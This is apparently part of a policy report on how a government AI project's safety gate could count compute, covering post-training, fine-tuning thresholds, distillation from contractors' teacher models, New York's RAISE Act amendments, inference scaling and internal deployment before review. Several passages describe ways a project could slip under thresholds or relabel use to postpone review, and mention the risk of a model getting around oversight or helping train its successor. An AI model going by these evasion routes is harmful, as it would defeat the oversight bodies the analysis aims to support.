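A FLOP of post-training can also improve a model's abilities more than a FLOP of pre-training. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which probably started from the same base and then had reasoning training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. Both claims are informed guesses, since OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures. Part of the gain comes from letting o1 reason for longer before it answers.

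R1-Zero is a cleaner example because the scores come from the same model before and after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, its score rose from 10% to 71%.

*RL Environments and RL for Science*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. By its account, 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. A gate on pre-training would have applied at most once in that time, to GPT-4o, and none of the later flagship models would have needed a new safety case. The Hastings-Woodhouse design does better because the Board votes after pre-training and again before internal deployment. Between those votes, though, the project could do much more post-training and would only have to send reports.

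People who agree to count reinforcement learning may still disagree about which parts of it to count. The model has to generate a huge number of attempts, and engineers usually call generating text "inference", not training. Suppose the project uses 8 × 10^26 FLOP to pre-train a model and then 4 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, three quarters of it to generate attempts. If the project counts only the work of adjusting the weights, it will report 9 × 10^26 FLOP instead of the full 1.2 × 10^27.

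Developers may also train separate "reward models" to score the attempts. That can take millions of sample answers, and Epoch AI notes that current rules don't count this compute. For an earlier Kimi model, Moonshot had AI models create practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. A safety gate should count the compute used for the attempts and the scoring, because the training can't happen without them. The compute used to create environments is harder to assign to a single model, since one environment might help to train many.

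### The 15% rule for fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos would not count small amounts of fine-tuning toward a model's training compute. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, too many for any regulator to track. They would also exclude fine-tuning that aligns a model with human preferences. They therefore set a threshold of 15% of the original training compute, at which they consider fine-tuning to be effectively retraining.

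The figure comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how models improve with scale. Pistillo and Villalobos use its data on test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In their version, loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. The standard deviation of the loss is about 1%, so they require a fall of 2% before they treat an improvement as real. Compute must then grow by a factor k, where

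k^(−0.15) = 0.98, so k = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. Once fine-tuning passes this level, it counts towards the threshold, whether the developer did it all at once or in instalments.

Their own illustration is a model of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which they say the rule would bring within the American threshold of 10^26. That doesn't follow, since another 15% would take the model to only about 1.7 × 10^25. The rule is easier to test on the sample gate:

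- The project pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^26. The fine-tuning is 37.5% of the original compute, so it counts. The total is 1.1 × 10^27, and the project needs approval.
- The project pre-trains a model with 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 1.3 × 10^26. The fine-tuning is 13.7%, so it doesn't count. The official total stays at 9.5 × 10^26, although the real one is 1.08 × 10^27.

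The exemption matters only if pre-training took more than about 8.7 × 10^26 FLOP (10^27 / 1.15). Below that, any fine-tuning large enough to cross the limit also exceeds 15% of pre-training compute. The exemption can leave at most 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP uncounted, so the rule is a fairly tight way of counting compute. But it needs a fixed definition of "original". If the project treated each tuned model as a new original, five rounds of fine-tuning at 14% each would nearly double the total compute (1.14^5 ≈ 1.93) without any round reaching 15%.

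The rule's derivation is weak because it treats fine-tuning as a little more pre-training and measures the benefit by how well the model predicts text. Reinforcement learning improves a model in other ways. The rule would count R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, at 20% of pre-training compute, but would probably exempt o1's reasoning training. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that there may be exceptions, and cite a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks using 0.1 to 1% of the pre-training compute. If a model can gain that much from 1%, no fixed percentage will reliably separate harmless adjustments from ones that add new abilities.

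The practical argument for an exemption is also weaker here, because the project's job scheduler could record every fine-tuning job. The project could reasonably count them all and rely on capability evaluations to detect large gains from small amounts of compute.

### Teachers, students and synthetic data

In distillation, a trained model (the teacher) helps train another (the student). In the strict form, the student learns to copy the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary text supplies only one next word at each point, while the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next word, so the student can learn more from the same sentence. In a looser form, the teacher writes new text, known as synthetic data, and the student trains on it like any other text. Copying probabilities usually requires close access to the teacher, but anyone who can buy the teacher's answers can use them as synthetic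 data.

Three amounts of compute go into producing a student model: its own training, the teacher's training, and the generation of the teacher's outputs. According to Epoch AI, current policies typically count only the student's own training. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, came to about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. But the student's abilities depend largely on the teacher's training, and even the EU's rule doesn't clearly count that.

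Pistillo and Villalobos assume that distillation and related methods can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of up to about ten. The studies they cite for this date from 2018 to 2023 and measure different things. TinyBERT, a language model from 2019, was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. Orca, from 2023, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Neither figure measures the compute an equally good model would have needed without a teacher.

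MiniLLM (2023) made that comparison, and its best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. In a 2018 reinforcement learning experiment, a student taught by several specialists matched an agent trained from scratch in about 9.6 times fewer steps. Later work found savings of 10 to 15 times for matching an earlier model, but only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it. Orca has 13 billion parameters, and BERT's students are far smaller. Tenfold is a fair guess at the saving from distillation in good conditions, but this evidence is too old and too mixed to give a reliable ratio for frontier models.

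### A contractor's teacher

Suppose a contractor has trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP for its own business. The government project then hires the contractor, has the model write a large body of text, and uses that text to train a student model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a government data centre.

Training the teacher took five times the compute that the sample gate allows, but the gate applies to the project, and the contractor trained the teacher on its own behalf. The student's training run uses 30% of the limit. The draft rule from the previous section doesn't close this gap, because it counts the compute behind "any earlier weights" that a model reuses, and the student reuses none.

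The student stays under the limit even when its total includes the compute the teacher uses to write the text. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If the teacher has 4 × 10^12 parameters and writes 10^13 tokens, that takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP and brings the student's total to 3.8 × 10^26. In the strict form of distillation, the teacher must process all the student's training text. For 5 × 10^13 tokens, that takes 4 × 10^26 FLOP and brings the total to 7 × 10^26, which is still under the limit.

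How worried the board should be depends on how much training compute distillation saves. If it reduces the compute needed by a factor of ten, the student is about as capable as a model trained from scratch with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the limit. If the factor is 2.5, the equivalent is 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which wouldn't have needed approval. The equivalent reaches the limit at a factor of about 3.3, and the published figures fall on both sides of that.

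A state could easily end up in this position without meaning to evade anything, because governments routinely buy from contractors. If a contractor delivers text as "curated training data", the project's engineers may not know that a model wrote it, and the accounts might list it as a dataset.

The gate works better when the project trains the teacher itself, because the teacher's own run then needs approval. Laws that apply only to released models are easier to avoid. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that trains an "incognito" teacher above the legal threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells a student that falls below the threshold. They note that the success of this tactic depends heavily on whether regulators look for unreleased models.

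Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models by distilling them from a much larger teacher, Behemoth, which it announced in April 2025 and apparently never released. Nothing suggests that Meta was trying to avoid a rule. Small models are cheaper and faster to run, so a company has an ordinary commercial reason to sell the student and keep the teacher. According to Epoch AI, one of the students, Maverick, was "codistilled", meaning it learned from its teacher while the teacher was still training. A rule that counted only the compute used on the teacher before the student's training began could therefore record far too little.

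### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to cover student models in the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), usually called the RAISE Act. The act defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model that a developer produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million. At that price, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the distillation clause would have covered student models starting at about a twentieth of the main compute threshold.

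Lapowsky writes in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the supporters included the clause so that the rules would apply to companies such as DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models this way.

The Act covered only nongovernmental organisations, so a government project would have been outside it. Its definition would also leave several gaps if used as a model for a gate. It required a "supervised learning technique", which might leave out a teacher that only scores the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The teacher had to be larger than the student, and the student's abilities had to be "similar or equivalent", so a project could argue that its student was somewhat weaker or good at only one subject. The clause covered a student of a frontier model but not a student of that student. The $5 million test applied only to the cost of "the final training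 run".

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million floor, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new definition is copied almost word for word from California's SB 53, which also counts post-training compute. But the amended text, from the New York State Senate, adds only the compute for changes that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". A student model with fresh weights is a new model, so its total excludes the teacher's compute.

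The official reasons for the amendments were general, and none of the statements quoted here mentions distillation. In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step towards reducing "patchwork policy".

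CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws, offers a more specific explanation for the deletion. It says the legislators "likely understood" that other techniques might produce small, powerful models that a distillation clause would miss. That is a reason to widen the clause, but a weak reason to delete it. Lapowsky reported before the signing that Hochul had proposed replacing the entire Act with California's text. The clause seems more likely to have disappeared because California had nothing like it. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources complained that the governor's office had "let China off the hook".

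Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that an Illinois law and a draft federal bill match California's definition. Maldonado would prefer a definition based on capabilities, partly because distillation and similar methods pass on much of a large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

### Three ways to cover a student

A gate could add the teacher's compute to the student's total. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower limit for any model that learned from another, calculated by dividing the usual limit by the expected saving in compute. They also propose covering every student of a teacher above the limit, however little compute the student used. The table shows when each version of the sample gate would require approval.

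| Student and teacher | Add the teacher's compute | Lower the limit tenfold, to 10^26 | Cover all students of a teacher above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 student, 5 × 10^27 teacher | Yes (5.3 × 10^27) | Yes | Yes |
| 9 × 10^25 student, 5 × 10^27 teacher | Yes (5.09 × 10^27) | No | Yes |
| 3 × 10^26 student, 9 × 10^26 teacher | Yes (1.2 × 10^27) | Yes | No |

An advantage of lowering the limit is that nobody needs to know how much compute the teacher took. But the right limit depends on how much compute distillation saves, which is uncertain. With a factor of 2.5, the limit for students would be 4 × 10^26, and the project could train the student in the contractor's case without approval. The lower limit would also be just as strict for the student of an old, weak model as for the student of the best model in the world.

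A rule that covers the students of large teachers is simpler to check, because the board needs only a yes or no about the teacher. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, covered modified and unmodified copies of large models, but a student trained from fresh weights isn't obviously a copy. A gate would have to cover models trained on a teacher's outputs as well as those built from its weights. It would also have to apply no matter who trained the teacher, or the contractor's model would again fall outside the gate.

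Adding the teacher's compute to the student's covers every case that the rule on large teachers covers, because a teacher above the limit puts its student above the limit too. It also covers chains of smaller models. The project might train a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, have it write many answers, keep the best, train a second model of the same size on them, and repeat this for a third. No single run comes near the limit, but each model may improve on the last. With the earlier models' compute added, the totals would be 4, 8 and 12 × 10^26 FLOP, so the third model would need approval. As with merged models, the sum probably exaggerates the third model's ability.

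The main cost of adding the teacher's compute is that it could apply to almost everything. The web contains a great deal of text written by large models, and a student that had read a few pages of it could inherit 5 × 10^27 FLOP. An exemption for small proportions of synthetic data would be risky, because a few thousand well-chosen worked solutions might teach a model more than a much larger amount of ordinary text. It makes more sense to ask whether the project deliberately used another model's output. The following invented wording would extend the draft rule in the previous section:

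> The total includes another model's training compute if the project trains a model on text or probabilities from that other model, obtained directly or through a supplier, or uses the other model to score the trained model's answers. The project counts that compute once, up to the end of the other model's training. If it cannot establish the figure, it must assume more than 10^27 FLOP. Models with less than 10^25 FLOP of their own training are exempt.

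The contractor's student now has a total of 5.3 × 10^27 FLOP, so the project needs a safety case before training it. A student of that student would inherit the total as well. The exemption for small experiments is set at 0.2% of the compute used to train the contractor's teacher. That is well below the 3% of its teacher's compute that DistilBERT, an early student, used to keep 97% of its teacher's abilities. A student below the limit could still be dangerous at one narrow task, which only testing that student would show.

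The wording excludes teachers that only sort or clean data. Developers use models extensively for this, so including those teachers would make nearly every new model a descendant of a large one. Even with this exclusion, a project that used a frontier model to grade answers would need a safety case for almost every model above 10^25 FLOP. To keep the work manageable, the board could approve a teacher and a described family of students together, up to a stated size and for stated purposes. It should still require tests on each student, because a student can surpass its teacher, especially when it learns from several.

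The project would have to add these links to each model's lineage, which records the earlier models, weights and generated data used to build it. Suppliers would have to declare which models generated the data they sell. An auditor could check a declaration against the supplier's usage logs, where 10^13 tokens of output would be easy to find.

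## Scaling by running models more

The rules discussed so far all measure training, so they don't apply when a project gets more out of an existing model without changing its weights. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its final version had an estimated Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves before playing. Without the search, the same network was rated 3,055, about the level of a top human professional.

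A project can get more from a trained model by spending more compute on each question to try to improve the answer, running more copies at once to get more work done, or building better tools that let the model take on tasks it couldn't manage alone. A limit on one of these doesn't stop the project from expanding the others.

### More compute per question

A model can use extra inference compute to reason for longer, revise its work, or make many attempts and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request can replace about 100 times more training compute. Beyond that the gains usually level off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

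Suppose the government project trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, 1% of what the sample gate allows. At the general rate, running it with 1,000 times the usual inference compute would make it perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The project could get even better performance from a model trained closer to the limit, and no part of the gate would apply.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose adding the training equivalent of any extra inference to a model's total compute. In their example, a developer raises inference compute from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but it is four. They count it as two orders of training compute, which takes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to 10^26. That total could still be right, because they expect most gains from extra inference to level off after about three orders.

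The baseline of 10^11 FLOP per request is a bigger problem, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs roughly that much for one token. At the usual ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, such a model has 9 × 10^10 parameters and uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would count as about a thousand times the baseline. If the sample gate used this formula literally, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would reach the limit by writing a few paragraphs.

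### Newer estimates of the exchange rate

The evidence behind these rates dates from 2021 to 2024 and mostly predates reasoning models. It includes work on board games, a 2022 coding system and a 2024 study of repeated sampling. Ord's more recent rule of thumb, that ten times more inference is equivalent to three to ten times more pre-training, relies on some of the same studies. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate 10^26 for the same model and increase.

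Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) studied actual reasoning models and estimated that the early ones gained about as much as they would have from ten times more pre-training, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly half the improvement came from extra training and half from longer thinking, which used 10 to 20 times more output tokens. If the two gains multiply, the longer thinking was worth about three times more pre-training, which is less than the older rates imply. But Epoch AI had to guess which earlier model to compare with, and calls its estimates highly uncertain.

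Extra inference does much better when compared with reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord read OpenAI's published charts as showing that 100 times more inference raised scores on a mathematics test as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that training methods have probably improved since. The 10,000-fold figure is weak evidence, but Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve.

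The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested models released between April 2025 and April 2026. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than usual and found that the benefit depended heavily on the task:

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
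| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models tended to do better at large budgets, partly because they could solve harder problems. McFadyen and colleagues don't convert the gains into training compute, and their results suggest that no single conversion would work, because a fixed rate would be too strict for medical questions and might be far too lax for hacking.

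A project could also plan for heavy inference from the start. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that the best way to pre-train a model changes if the developer knows how much compute will be available for repeated attempts. As the title suggests, it can be better to train a smaller model on more data than usual and then let it try each problem many times. Managers who expected trouble with the board could choose a design that needed less training and more inference. They might also choose it just because it was cheaper.

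### More copies at once

The chips that train a model can later run many copies of it. The earlier cluster performs 10^20 operations a second. A model with 2 × 10^12 parameters needs about 4 × 10^12 operations per token, so the cluster can produce 25 million tokens a second, enough for 500,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Real systems would run fewer copies, because chips often run less efficiently when generating text. If the project doubles the cluster, it can run twice as many copies without any new training.

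A project has to divide its chips between running more copies of a model and giving each copy more compute per task. As Ord points out, a project that uses 100 times more compute on each task can work on only 1% as many tasks at once. Limiting only the number of copies or only the compute per task might therefore encourage the project to increase the other.

Copies can also work on the same problem, which makes the two harder to separate. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, ran four coding agents for up to 100 million tokens on problems where solutions can keep getting better. The agents improved more and more slowly, until extra tokens helped less than starting again independently would have. On a shape-packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens between three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points, which means having the better solution about 82% of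 the time. If a rule limited each session to 40 million tokens, the project could comply by splitting the work this way and get a better answer than one unrestricted session would have given. The rule therefore has to add up the compute of every copy working on a task.

### Better tools around the model

Developers usually run a model inside software that lets it search files, execute code, keep notes and start other agents. Even basic software can help. McFadyen and colleagues had models summarise their earlier work so that they could continue past the normal limit on how much text they can handle at once. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers raised scores by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong. A project with a good automatic checker, such as a laboratory simulator, could get a similar benefit on its own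 problems.

FLOP can't measure this kind of improvement, since a better checker may reduce the compute a task needs. California's vetoed SB 1047 addressed tools by covering a copy of a large model "that has been combined with other software". That wording is broad enough to include almost any product, but it applied only if the original model was already over the training threshold. The practical way to measure the effect of tools is to test the model with the tools it will have, and to test again after a major change. The next section covers permissions, which determine the systems a model may reach inside the project.

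### Controls that already exist

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's emerging code for frontier AI, and finds that none imposes a duty concerning inference. That is true of their compute thresholds but slightly overstates the gap in Europe. According to Ord, the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute. That duty would not normally apply to a model that stayed below the training threshold.

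Ansari also rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference:

- Fifteen rest on technology that large AI providers already offer, including counting tokens, tracing requests to an account, limiting how fast a customer can use a model, restricting its tools and shutting down access.
- Two could be ready in two to three years. One of them runs a model inside protected hardware that can prove which model produced an answer.
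- Two need more research, including mathematical proofs that a stated computation took place.
- One, measuring the electricity used by each request, is still speculative.

A good rating means that the basic technology is in commercial use, not that the control would stop someone determined to get around it. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

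Ansari finds none of the 20 controls adequate against a state that runs AI for itself and doesn't want to cooperate. Only three are even partly effective: protected hardware, signed records of tool use, and rate limits. Most of the others fail because a state can run the model on its own machines, away from the company whose meters and filters the control depends on. A government project could have a similar problem, since even a token counter that works perfectly won't help the board if the managers can switch it off or edit its records.

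### Three possible triggers

**Compute per task.** A trigger of 5 million tokens would cover the gains on Humanity's Last Exam, but it would also catch routine programming. Evaluators commonly allow up to about 16 million tokens for a single SWE-Bench Pro task, where more tokens hardly help. Staff would also have to decide what counts as one task, and could split a long investigation into several. Tying the trigger to what the board knows from testing each model would be better. For example, if the project tested a model for dangerous abilities with up to 20 million tokens per task, it would need new tests before allowing 50 million.

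**Total inference for AI research.** This is the most useful of the three for a project that might use its models to build their successors. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that when AI can fully automate AI research, a developer will be able to run the equivalent of about 20,000 copies in parallel. On the cluster above, 20,000 copies each writing 50 tokens a second would use 4% of the chips and about 3 × 10^25 FLOP a quarter. A trigger at 10^25 FLOP a quarter would give the board some warning.

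A high total doesn't mean that the research is succeeding. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that try to improve other models through post-training. On the hardest benchmark, the agents used about 14 million extra tokens but solved only one more problem, because they kept refining their original strategy when they needed a different one. The trigger would therefore sometimes go off without good reason, which seems acceptable if it only requires a review. A greater weakness is that a project could record work on training software as "engineering" or "maintenance", so the definition should include any work that helps to design, train or test a model.

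**Agents running at once** are easy to count, but a limit on their number is easy to get around. One agent can start a hundred helpers, and an agent that runs ten times faster can do the work of ten. Counting agents is useful for detecting sudden growth, but total compute is a better basis for a limit.

Any fixed limit will also go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. One OpenAI model needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and a newer one needed about 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold, because each token from the newer model was more expensive. FLOP would therefore be a steadier unit than tokens, but the board would still have to review the limits at least once a year.

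### Ordinary use and the project's own meters

The main objection to such limits is that they would regulate everyday work. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that training thresholds are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If inference counts toward the limit, the same model can be under or over it depending on what someone asks it to do. Pistillo and Villalobos add that hundreds of models are small enough to escape training thresholds but could benefit from heavy inference, far too many for a regulator to watch. Ansari warns that monitoring individual requests starts to resemble surveillance of private communications.

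These objections are strong for a law covering the public, but weaker for a government project that runs a few models in its own data centres. The project's job scheduler could log inference as well as training, and commercial systems already record the tokens used by each request. The log would need to include the model, the amount of compute, the team and the purpose, but not the content of the question. Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest that high running costs may discourage developers from using this loophole. Those costs would be less likely to deter a state that wanted excellent answers to a few military or scientific questions.

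The rule would have to cover models too small for the sample gate. Ord (2025) suggests a lower training threshold for models adapted to use a lot of inference, about a hundredth of the usual one, while acknowledging that it would make the rules more complicated. For the sample gate that would be 10^25 FLOP. An invented rule might read:

> For any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the board sets a maximum compute per task, counting every copy that works on it, and a quarterly limit on total compute for AI research. The project must test the model with up to the maximum compute per task and with the tools the model will use. The project needs the board's approval to exceed either limit or to add a major new tool.

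Below those limits, staff could use the model without asking anyone. The board would need its own copy of the usage records, sent automatically, so it could include inference when comparing the project's reported compute with the cluster's capacity.

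## Internal use before review

The second half of the sample gate requires an approved safety case before deployment. If "deployment" means release to the public, a government project might never trigger this requirement. Its users would be its own staff, analysts at other agencies and contractors with security clearances, who could all reach the model through the project's servers. The weights would stay in the project's custody, and people could rely on the model for years without a review.

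*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment, meaning use only within the organisation that built a system, from development, because an internally deployed system is already doing useful work. Internal deployment can also be riskier than a public release. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request, and may let the model change private code or start training runs. An outside customer's chatbot can't do either on the company's servers.

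The phrase "within the organisation" is ambiguous when the organisation is a government. If an intelligence agency uses the project's model, lawyers could describe this as one organisation supplying another, or as the government using its own system, which would not count as deployment.

### Labels that postpone review

Models often come into use gradually. In the invented timeline below, the board has approved training a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but the project hasn't yet asked for approval to deploy it.

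| Day | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 researchers study how the model behaves | Research use |
| 15 | 10 engineers let it fix bugs in the project's training software | Experiment |
| 45 | 300 staff start using it for daily work | Pilot |
| 90 | 1,500 analysts at an intelligence agency use it on live cases | Operational test |
| 120 | The model starts training runs for its successor | Research use |
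| 200 | 400 contractors get access through the project's servers | Preview |

By day 200, more than 2,000 people have used the model and it is helping to build the next one. No document records a deployment, because people chose other labels, each defensible at the time.

The timeline applies the term "research use" to two very different activities. On day 1 it refers to people studying the model, but on day 120 it refers to the model doing research whose results go into its successor. An exemption for "research" would cover both unless the wording distinguished them.

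An "experiment" ought to end with someone studying the results before going further, but the bug fixes from day 15 stay in the training software whatever the results are. The term "operational test" makes ordinary work sound like evaluation. The analysts on day 90 act on the model's answers, so a wrong answer does as much harm as it would after formal deployment.

Governments sometimes exempt pilots from safety requirements because a pilot ought to be small and short. The US budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, told federal agencies to take minimum precautions with high-impact uses of AI, but exempted pilots of limited scale and duration. It covered agencies' use of AI in their own work, not the building of frontier models. The exemption makes sense there, since an agency can learn from a small trial before it pays for a full assessment. A similar exemption in the sample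 gate would need numerical limits on scale and duration. Without them, the project could call a release to 300 users a limited pilot, then call a release to 1,500 users at another agency a second one.

Calling a model a "preview" suggests that a finished version is coming and that the review can wait for it. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, weeks before it published a safety report. The label delayed the report, though not necessarily the testing, so people were using the model before they could read the test results. A state project could keep a model in preview indefinitely, because no customer would be waiting for the final version.

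### Internal use in US law

Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, treat internal use. The narrowest definition of "deploy" is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It defines the term as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". The bill would ban developers from deploying an advanced system without complying with its evaluation programme. It would also require them to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request.

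The second duty arguably applies even to systems the developer never releases, but the ban doesn't, so a developer that refused to cooperate could keep using its model internally. The department would also have to know which developers to ask, and Kwon and Casper point out that regulators get no signal that a purely internal system exists. A government would know about its own project, but if the Department of Energy, which already leads the Genesis Mission, also ran an AGI project, it would be requesting the weights from itself.

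California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party. They also have separate rules for internal use, which apply to large developers:

- The developer's published safety framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- The developer must review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
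- The developer must send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments every quarter.

Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, how long they use the model, how many systems the model can reach, or how much the developer relies on its work, and these measures can conflict. If the project has 3,000 staff, the pilot on day 45 reaches 10% of them, which a lawyer might not call extensive. The model's use in the training runs on day 120 probably matters most, but it involves only a handful of people, fewer than any other use in the timeline.

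The quarterly summaries are useful because they don't depend on anyone deciding that use has become extensive. But they can arrive months after the use begins, they don't include the underlying test data, and they don't require the state's approval.

### Own use and research in EU law

The EU's AI Act applies to providers that put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that this covers a developer that makes a system available to its own staff. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and agencies, so a project wouldn't be exempt just because it is part of a government. Under general EU guidance on product rules, a product enters service when the end user first uses it for its intended purpose. On that reading, the model in the timeline enters service by day 15.

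The Act covers general-purpose models when a developer places them "on the market". Under Recital 97, if a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model also counts as on the market. Staff usually need an interface, tools and access to files to get much use from a model, so Pistillo concludes that the Act covers most internal use of these models.

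The same recital contains an exception, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote. The duties don't apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for third parties, as long as the use doesn't affect people's rights. A state project with no customers could invoke this exception, but it would have more trouble meeting the condition about rights, since intelligence work often affects them.

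The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system enters service, so this exemption ends once staff begin to use the system. Article 2(6) excludes systems that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo considers this exemption narrow, because science must be the only reason for both building the system and using it. The Act treats product-oriented research separately, which suggests that using a model to build a better commercial model isn't "scientific".

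To find the boundary, Pistillo looks at the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented work. Work counts as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Scaling up a production process counts as product-oriented. Applied to AI, this distinction would exempt a small model trained to reveal how neural networks work, but not a system that makes training more efficient. Pistillo acknowledges that scale is a doubtful test, since the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and plainly scientific. Purpose is also hard to determine when a general discovery can end up in the next product. A government project devoted to science, like Genesis, would have a better claim to this exemption than a company would.

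Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memo, mainly concludes that the Act applies once a developer deploys a system, internally or externally, unless the system is only for science. But it also says the question is open.

Kwon and Casper agree that "own use" can cover internal deployment, that Recital 97 brings in most general-purpose models, and that the science exemption shouldn't cover using AI to speed up commercial development. They cite Pistillo's memo for these points, so their agreement adds little independent support. They worry more about what regulators would see. The EU's code of practice requires developers to provide a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market, but for a system used only internally, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the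 company's procedures. This doesn't fit easily with the reading of Recital 97 that they accept, since a model that counts as on the market should presumably need the detailed report too.

None of this would reach a purely military project. Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Models at work before release

Long periods of internal use are normal. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

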